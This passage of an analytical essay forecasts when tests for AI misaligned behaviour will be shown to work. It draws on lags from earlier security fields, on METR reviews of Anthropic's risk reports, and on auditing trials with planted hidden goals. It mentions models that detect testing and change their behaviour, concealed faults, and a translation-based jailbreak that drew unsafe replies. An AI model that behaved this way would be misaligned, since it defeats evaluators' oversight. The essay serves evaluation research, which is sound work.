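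METR's work shows how fast evaluators' access has grown. In October 2025 it reviewed *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which assessed the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models and served as practice for possible later obligations. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The Japanese editor Kanehiro Akinai (2026) reported that in October 2026 Anthropic began to give six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team, and that Anthropic has no right to veto publication of their risk analysis.

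The best-known review came just before those terms applied. In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report that concluded, among other things, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing.

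The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Non-public examples they saw suggested that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied. Because their conclusion depends mainly on the models' limited capability, it will stop being reassuring as models improve, even if the tests stay the same.

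Better access has not made all the evidence public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions. In a companion review, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed one of Anthropic's early-warning thresholds. Readers have to take much of the reasoning behind such judgements on trust.

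OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo, on 16 November 2026. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive promised in September.

The evaluators' independence is also in dispute. The more than 100 signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), ask for full editorial control and no payment that depends on the findings. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises the forum's own standard for overlooking recent employment at an AI company and pending job offers. Evaluators who depend on a company for future access also have a reason to go easy on it, as Bak-Coleman points out, and no conflict-of-interest rule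 would remove that pressure.

### Whether the field is maturing quickly

AI evaluation reached its early milestones sooner than most earlier security fields did. The first tools arrived within three years of GPT-3 going on sale, and outsiders were checking the tests themselves within five. Web applications took 11 years to reach that stage. AI developers also publish reviews that criticise them, whereas many makers of industrial monitoring products avoided an open contest. Techniques are still improving. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) describes a Google DeepMind trial that uses cryptographically secured environments to build trust in proprietary benchmarks.

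But much of this rapid growth has been in tools, documents and access. Auditors have found some planted faults, but their results range from 13 per cent to three teams in four, on a narrow range of faults. AI systems also change faster than websites did, and they can react to being tested. FAR.AI's workshop summary reports that evaluators often run models with a fraction of the computing power available in real use, which can hide what the models are able to do. Access still depends largely on voluntary agreements. There is strong evidence that evaluation has grown rapidly, but only weak evidence in all three areas that the tests catch most of what they look for.

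### Dates and lags

Several dates depend on judgement. Capability tests had a shared method in 2022 if HELM counts as one, and it is too early to know how many assessors will adopt the 2026 guidance. The date for required assessment of capability comes from the EU rule, as does the date for misaligned behaviour, through the code of practice. The EU rule also requires adversarial testing, but of models rather than applications, so required security testing of applications has no date. Under China's rule, that date would be 2023. Marks and colleagues worked for a developer, so the independent test of audits for misaligned behaviour dates from UK AISI's sandbagging game later in 2025.

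Each cell gives three lags in years, counted from 2020, 2022 and 2025. ≤ means that the milestone may have come earlier, and ≥ means that it had not been reached by December 2026.

| Milestone | Security of AI applications | Capability | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| First dedicated tool | 2023 at the latest (garak): ≤3 / ≤1 / ≤−2 | 2021 at the latest (EleutherAI): ≤1 / ≤−1 / ≤−4 | 2022 at the latest (Perez and colleagues): ≤2 / ≤0 / ≤−3 |
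| Shared test method | 2025 (OWASP guides): 5 / 3 / 0 | 2026 (NAAIMES): 6 / 4 / 1 | not reached: ≥6 / ≥4 / ≥1 |
| Required assessment | no year assigned | 2025 (EU AI Act): 5 / 3 / 0 | 2025 (EU AI Act and code): 5 / 3 / 0 |
| Tools independently tested | 2024 (Brokman and colleagues): 4 / 2 / −1 | 2024 (Greenblatt and colleagues): 4 / 2 / −1 | 2025 (UK AISI): 5 / 3 / 0 |
| Tools shown to work | not reached: ≥6 / ≥4 / ≥1 | not reached: ≥6 / ≥4 / ≥1 | not reached: ≥6 / ≥4 / ≥1 |

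## What the past lags imply for AI evaluation

None of the earlier security technologies has tools that outsiders have clearly shown to work. Even software containers, the newest, have gone 13 years without such tools. AI evaluation has gone six years without them, counting from the year OpenAI began selling GPT-3. Getting such tools in the next few years would therefore be unusual, and the past cases allow a rough estimate of how unusual.

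### A question with a definite answer

A forecast that AI evaluation will "mature by 2030" is hard to prove wrong, because people can argue afterwards about what counts as mature. The following question leaves less room for argument:

*By the end of 2030, will outsiders have published a trial in which a test for misaligned behaviour found more than half of the planted faults?*

The people who run the trial must work for neither the model's developer nor the test's maker. The trial must cover at least ten kinds of hidden fault in models less than a year old. The testers must not know which models have faults, and the published results must include false alarms.

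Without such conditions, the answer might already be yes. In Anthropic's 2025 auditing exercise, three of four teams found a model's hidden goal, but Anthropic ran the trial itself and that goal was the only fault it planted. A test could also find every fault by flagging every model, which would make it useless.

An easier question is whether, by the same date, many assessors will be using a method for testing for misaligned behaviour that a neutral body has published. Shared test methods were eventually developed for all five earlier technologies, so there are five complete lags to compare.

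### The rank rule

Suppose that nothing marks a new case in advance as likely to be faster or slower than *n* past ones. Each of the *n* + 1 cases is then equally likely to be the slowest, so:

chance that the new lag exceeds the longest past lag = 1 ÷ (n + 1)

With five past cases, the new lag has a 1/6 chance of being longer than all five, a 1/6 chance of being shorter than all five, and a 4/6 chance of falling within their range. The rule uses only the order of the lags, so one extreme case doesn't distort it as it would an average. But it can't be used to estimate how far the new lag might exceed the longest past one.

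The forecast must also account for the time already passed. Suppose the five past lags were 3, 5, 8, 13 and 15 years, and the new case has already waited 4 years. Before accounting for that wait, the past lags divide the possible lengths of the new lag into six ranges, each with a 1/6 chance.

1. The new case did not finish within 3 years, which rules out the first stretch and its 1/6.
2. Year 4 is halfway between 3 and 5. If the chance is spread evenly within that gap, half of the second 1/6 has gone too, or 1/12.
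3. The chance that remains is 1 − 1/6 − 1/12 = 3/4.
4. The chance of a wait longer than 15 years is now 1/6 ÷ 3/4 = 2/9.

The wait has raised that chance from 17 to 22 per cent. The even spread within each gap is an extra assumption, and with so few cases this assumption can affect the answer considerably.

### The forecast from the real lags

The five technologies took 2, 4, 9, 10 and 34 years from first deployment to get a shared test method. Counting from 2020, AI has gone 6 years without one for misaligned behaviour. At the start, the estimated chance of it taking more than 6 years was 60 per cent, and the chance of a method arriving between year 6 and year 10, which is 2030, was about 27 per cent. Since the first 6 years have already passed, the chance of a shared method by 2030 is now 27 out of 60, or about 44 per cent.

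Starting the count in 2022, when ChatGPT came out, cuts the chance of a shared method by 2030 to 20 per cent, because 2030 is only year 8 and web applications and mobile apps got their methods after 9 and 10 years. Counting from 2025, and comparing with lags measured from mass use, gives a 38 per cent chance. For all three start dates, a shared method becomes more likely than not at some point between about 2032 and 2035.

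The main question is harder to answer because no past case has a complete lag from first deployment to tools shown to work. Cloud services have no coded date, and the other four cases are censored, with lags of at least 13, 18, 31 and 47 years. To reach the milestone by 2030, AI would need a lag of no more than 10 years, which is shorter than all four. Under the rank rule, AI has a 1 in 5 chance of being the fastest of the five, so its chance of reaching the milestone by 2030 is at most 20 per cent.

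To get a more specific figure, we can assume that the 1/5 chance is spread evenly over the first 13 years, the lowest estimate of the shortest past lag. After excluding the 6 years that have passed, the chance of success between now and the end of 2030 is about 7 per cent.

| Start date for AI | Years waited by 2026 | Years available by 2030 | Chance of a shared method by 2030 | Chance that tests are shown to work by 2030 |
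|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 (GPT-3 on sale) | 6 | 10 | 44% | 7%, ceiling 20% |
| 2022 (ChatGPT) | 4 | 8 | 20% | 7%, ceiling 20% |
| 2025 (mass use) | 1 | 5 | 38% | 8%, ceiling 25% |

The ceiling is higher in the last row because containers reached mass use only about two years ago, too recently to count as a slow case. That leaves three technologies to compare AI with instead of four. The last column also applies to capability tests and to security tests of AI applications, which have the same start dates and have not reached the last milestone either.

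The sample favours technologies whose lags people had complained about, but this matters less than usual here, because people complain about AI evaluation too.

### Reasons to expect a shorter lag

AI's record is some evidence that it differs from the earlier cases. Independent tests and the first legal duty to assess models both came within 5 years, counting from 2020, which is sooner than for any of the earlier technologies. If the count starts at mass use instead, AI is among the faster cases but not exceptional. Fast early progress has also been a poor predictor of whether a technology reaches the last milestone, which smart contracts still haven't reached.

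AI can also help build and run its own tests, much as agents built audit tools for Trail of Bits. Gaikwad cites benchmarks on which automated attackers found more vulnerabilities than human red teams, faster and at lower cost.

Automation is best at searching a list of harms that somebody has already written. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* points out that an automation framework cannot help users decide which kinds of failure to test for. A small experiment by Gaikwad shows how an incomplete list can miss failures. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with public weights, gave no unsafe replies to 75 harmful requests in English from a standard benchmark. When the requests were machine-translated into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, it gave 35 unsafe replies in 375 attempts. The rate is rough because another model judged the replies and no native speaker checked them, but an evaluator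 who tested only in English would have reported no unsafe replies.

The same experiment also shows the value of automation, because it took about two hours on a laptop once someone had thought of the other languages. Newer agents can do more than vary prompts. In the Dedaub comparison, they found faults that human auditors had missed. Automation therefore gives us good reason to expect more tests soon, but less reason to expect early proof that they cover what matters.

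Fast adoption has drawn attention to the problem early. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta recall in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) that when ChatGPT came out, few people in AI had heard of red-teaming unless they came from the military or computer security. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time. Yet the field still had no consensus on the scope, structure or assessment criteria of such exercises. Mobile apps also spread quickly, and their testing tools still have not reached the last milestone.

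More money and methods inherited from older fields should also help. In *AI Red Teaming*, the US cybersecurity agency CISA urges AI evaluators to build on more than four decades of software testing instead of reinventing it. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes a new open-source platform for reporting AI flaws and coordinating the response, which the AI community had lacked.

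COVID-19 vaccines are the best precedent for spending money to get results faster, but their developers already knew how to tell whether a vaccine worked. Evaluators of misaligned behaviour have no measure of success that is as widely accepted, so nobody knows how to design the trials that extra funding would speed up.

### Reasons to expect a longer lag

The AI systems being tested keep changing. Aviation has a strict rule for a similar problem, according to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026), which promotes a framework for AI governance documents. Engineers who certify aircraft software must first qualify some of the tools they use. If a tool changes, they must analyse the effects and requalify the affected parts. If only the environment it runs in changes, they must show that the new environment is equivalent to the old one. A similar rule for AI tests would require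 new evidence for each major model.

If a fault never appears in N independent test runs, evaluators can be 95 per cent confident that its real rate is below about 3 ÷ N. The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 occurred in about one run in 23,500. Showing that a new model breaks in less often than that would take roughly 70,500 clean runs, and its successor would need the same number of new runs. This is feasible for automated tests, since Anthropic's review covered 141,006 runs, but much harder for tests that need days of human attention.

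A model may also detect that it is being tested and change its behaviour. Most things tested with earlier tools could not do this, although some mobile apps detect analysis tools and hide their behaviour. Evaluators can respond by examining a model's internal workings, as the successful teams in the Anthropic exercise could, or its behaviour in real use. But planted faults may be easier to find than faults that nobody planted and that the model conceals. The answer to the 2030 question could therefore be yes while the more important problem of finding those concealed faults remains unsolved.

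Finally, evaluators have no agreed list of faults. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, contrasts advanced AI with nuclear power and aerospace, where engineers can specify and bound the ways a system fails. A general-purpose model is used in settings that nobody can list in advance. The EU's code of practice calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but experts do not agree on what that is.

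AI evaluation also has no agreed pass mark. Levy and Perl (2026) write in *Bounding the Black Box* that a critical aircraft function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours of operation, while the major AI rules set no such figure. They propose that an authority choose an acceptable failure rate and a statistical tool estimate an upper limit on the system's actual rate. The tool's estimates came within 1 per cent of exact results on networks of about 300 neurons. However, it measures errors caused by random variations in the input, so it would not reveal a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

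AI evaluators may lack a shared list of faults only temporarily. Web testers had no shared ranking of faults until volunteers wrote one in 2003. Help Net Security's *Be a good AI ancestor* (2026) recommends taking the same path with AI by defining red lines, testing for them and proving compliance. Evaluators can also plant faults and use those as the list for any single trial. People will then dispute whether the planted faults are the right ones, as they did for web scanners and smart contracts.

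These arguments favour a faster forecast for tools and shared methods. They are closer to balanced for the last milestone, because most of the extra speed is in building tests and most of the extra difficulty is in proving that they work. Expert judgement gives little reason to change the forecast much. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that AI forecasting does not have enough forecasts with known outcomes to measure anyone's accuracy. Under Kahneman and Tversky's formula, an expert with no record of successful prediction should move the forecast very little.

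### A simulated market for AI tests

Better-designed tests might shorten the lag, and one experiment tried a popular design in a simulated market. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) modelled six AI developers, an evaluator, a regulator, the media, four kinds of funder and 51 groups of customers. In each of 40 monthly rounds, developers divided their budgets between research, safety and product. Customers then chose among the developers, based partly on benchmark scores. Depending on the run, either language models or fixed rules made the decisions for developers, funders and the regulator.

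The researchers compared public benchmarks with private versions whose contents developers could not see. They measured the gap between a model's score on each benchmark and how well the model served customers who needed the skills the benchmark tested. In the runs with language models, private versions narrowed the gap on 10 of 13 benchmarks and widened it on the other three, which tested clinical reasoning, legal reasoning and following instructions.

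The gap can widen because a private test may measure a slightly different mix of skills. Suppose a model scores 50 on medical knowledge and 80 on general reasoning. A public test that gives knowledge 70 per cent of the weight scores the model at 59 (0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 80). If the private version weights the two equally, the score rises to 65, although the model has not improved and doctors find it no more useful. In runs where the private tests kept the public weights, no benchmark's gap widened consistently.

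Private questions should therefore help in most cases, provided that evaluators check what the hidden version measures. How much they would help in practice is unknown. Dave and colleagues chose the simulation's skill weights themselves and treat it as a source of hypotheses that "predicts no real market". They explained how the simulation could test audits and disclosure rules but did not run those experiments, so it provides no evidence that such measures would make the last milestone come earlier.

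### Objections to the reference class

Any case belongs to many classes, and an estimate about it can depend on which class is used. For example, a fifty-year-old English smoker belongs to the classes of fifty-year-olds, English people and smokers, which have different life expectancies. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that this difficulty affects all the main interpretations of probability, not just the one that defines it as a frequency. A probability is always relative to some class or condition, and deciding which one should guide a decision requires a further argument.

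The earlier cases show how much freedom this gives a forecaster.

| Comparison | Lag from first deployment to assessment shown to work | Date implied for AI, from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| AES cipher | negative, since analysts tested it before use | before 2020 |
| Smart contracts | at least 11 years | after 2031 |
| Web applications | at least 31 years | after 2051 |
| Cars | 98 years | 2118 |

Choosing the reference class before calculating the answer makes it harder to pick cases that give a preferred date, such as the cipher for an early one or cars for a late one. The five security technologies are a reasonable choice because in each case outsiders had to find faults in complex systems that were already in use. But the five are not independent. If the four with usable dates count as only two separate cases, the ceiling for 2030 rises from 1/5 to 1/3.

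Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, raised a different objection in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021). Researchers have tested particular methods for using past cases, but people now also apply the label "outside view" to loose analogies, extrapolated trends and deference to experts, which makes these seem as credible as the tested methods. Kokotajlo recommends dropping the phrase and naming the specific method instead. Named that way, the rank rule is reference class forecasting with very few cases, and the comparisons with ciphers and cars are only analogies.

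The comparison with older fields can also mislead. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, point out that evaluators in other fields check products against standards that experts and affected groups have already negotiated. In AI, the evaluations come first and people treat them as standards, so a developer that designs its own test can decide what safety means. This also weakens the forecast, because outsiders could show that a test finds most planted faults of the kinds its designers chose, even if the public cares about other kinds.

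Abdu and Jacobs add that companies can use such comparisons to argue for delay. They cite Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who told a US Senate subcommittee that AI testing was much less developed than testing for aircraft and cars, and asked for money for measurement research. They interpret this as a case for postponing regulation. The history of cars does not support delay, because the United States made crash standards compulsory in 1968, 26 years before Kahane showed that good crash-test scores were associated with fewer deaths.

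### Whether AI red-teaming is at the level of 2005

In one popular comparison, Adversa AI's *What Can Generative AI Red Teaming Learn from Cyber Red Teaming*, a vendor's blog post from August 2025, puts AI red-teaming at the maturity level of "cyber security circa 2005". The post summarises a study from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, but the date appears in the vendor's own conclusion and is not one of the study's findings.

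In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), several of them from the same institute, draw on a review of 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on the older kind of red-teaming. They find that AI red-teaming lacks mature tools, and that most of its open-source tools are research code that nobody regularly maintains. None of the AI papers reported planning an exercise with the system's owner beforehand, and none of the older kind reported attacking an AI component. Sinha and colleagues make no comparison with 2005, and published papers may not reflect what companies do privately, but the evidence supports a claim that the field is immature.

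The date can at least be compared with the record for web applications.

| Milestone | Web applications in 2005 | AI applications in August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First dedicated tool | reached | reached |
| Shared test method | reached | reached |
| Required assessment | not reached | not reached |
| Tools independently tested | not reached | reached |
| Tools shown to work | not reached | not reached |

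The two columns are similar, with AI slightly ahead. A comparison with industrial control systems, which had reached none of the milestones in 2005, would be far too pessimistic. The comparison with web scanners is discouraging as a forecast, because they have still not reached the last milestone 21 years after 2005. If AI security followed the same course from 2025, its tools would not be shown to work before 2046.

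Sinha and colleagues also point out that programmers can fix many ordinary software flaws with a small change to the code, while many well-known flaws in AI models have no known fix. For over a decade, researchers have studied how small alterations to images can fool image classifiers, but they have made little progress in preventing these errors. Even if a test found such flaws, owners would still have to limit the damage in other ways, such as restricting what the model can access.

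### Forecasts of AI capability

The timing matters most relative to what the models will be able to do. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all the contributing forecasters at the AI Futures Project think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Based on past lags, there is only about a 2 per cent chance that outsiders will have shown by then that tests for misaligned behaviour work.

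Other forecasts leave more time. Sarma and colleagues cite a large survey of AI researchers whose middle estimate for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. The survey dates from 2023, and its estimate had moved 13 years closer in a single year, so it is a weak guide to what researchers think now. Even to reach the last milestone by 2047, AI evaluation would have to develop faster than assessment methods did for both web applications and industrial control systems. Under the rank rule, the chance of that is at most 1/3.

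If AI systems take over AI research, as the AI Futures Project forecasts, the past cases also become a worse guide, because people did the work in all of them. AI systems could design, build and run tests much faster. But the models being tested would be more capable too, and the AI systems evaluating them might share their faults. Outsiders would still need a way to check the evaluators.

A forecaster can combine the two possibilities:

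chance by 2030 = p × 40% + (1 − p) × 7%

Here p is the chance that AI takes over most AI research by about 2028. The 7 per cent comes from the past lags, and the 40 per cent is a judgement about how much such a change would help. The result is about 10 per cent if p is 10 per cent, 24 per cent if p is 50 per cent, and 30 per cent if p is 70 per cent. A range of 10 to 30 per cent is therefore a reasonable forecast for the 2030 question. The forecast depends more on expectations about AI research than on any detail of the earlier technologies.

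### Calendar years and model generations

Measuring the lag in years may also hide how quickly the tested technology changes. Suppose it takes 18 months to build a test and have outsiders check it, and a developer releases a major new model every 6 months. The results will then describe a model that is three generations old. Mobile testers had a milder version of this problem when a new version of Android left most leak-finding tools out of date.

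Android has had roughly one major version a year, so mobile testers have gone about 18 versions without reaching the last milestone. At two major models a year, AI evaluators would also have waited about 18 generations by 2029.

Calendar years remain the right unit for the steps that people still do at their usual pace, such as negotiating access, agreeing a standard and passing a law. They also allow comparison with capability forecasts. But a year is too coarse a unit for the tests themselves. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often stop distinguishing between the best models within two years of release, and that yearly assessments will be too slow if AI transforms the economy in the late 2020s. They recommend reassessing plans when particular events happen, such as AI automating more than half of AI research.

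Evaluators could apply the same idea to the 2030 question by asking it again for every major model. They would record how many months after the model's release it took outsiders to measure the share of planted faults that the tests find in it. If that delay is longer than the time between models, the evidence will always be about a model that its developer has already replaced.
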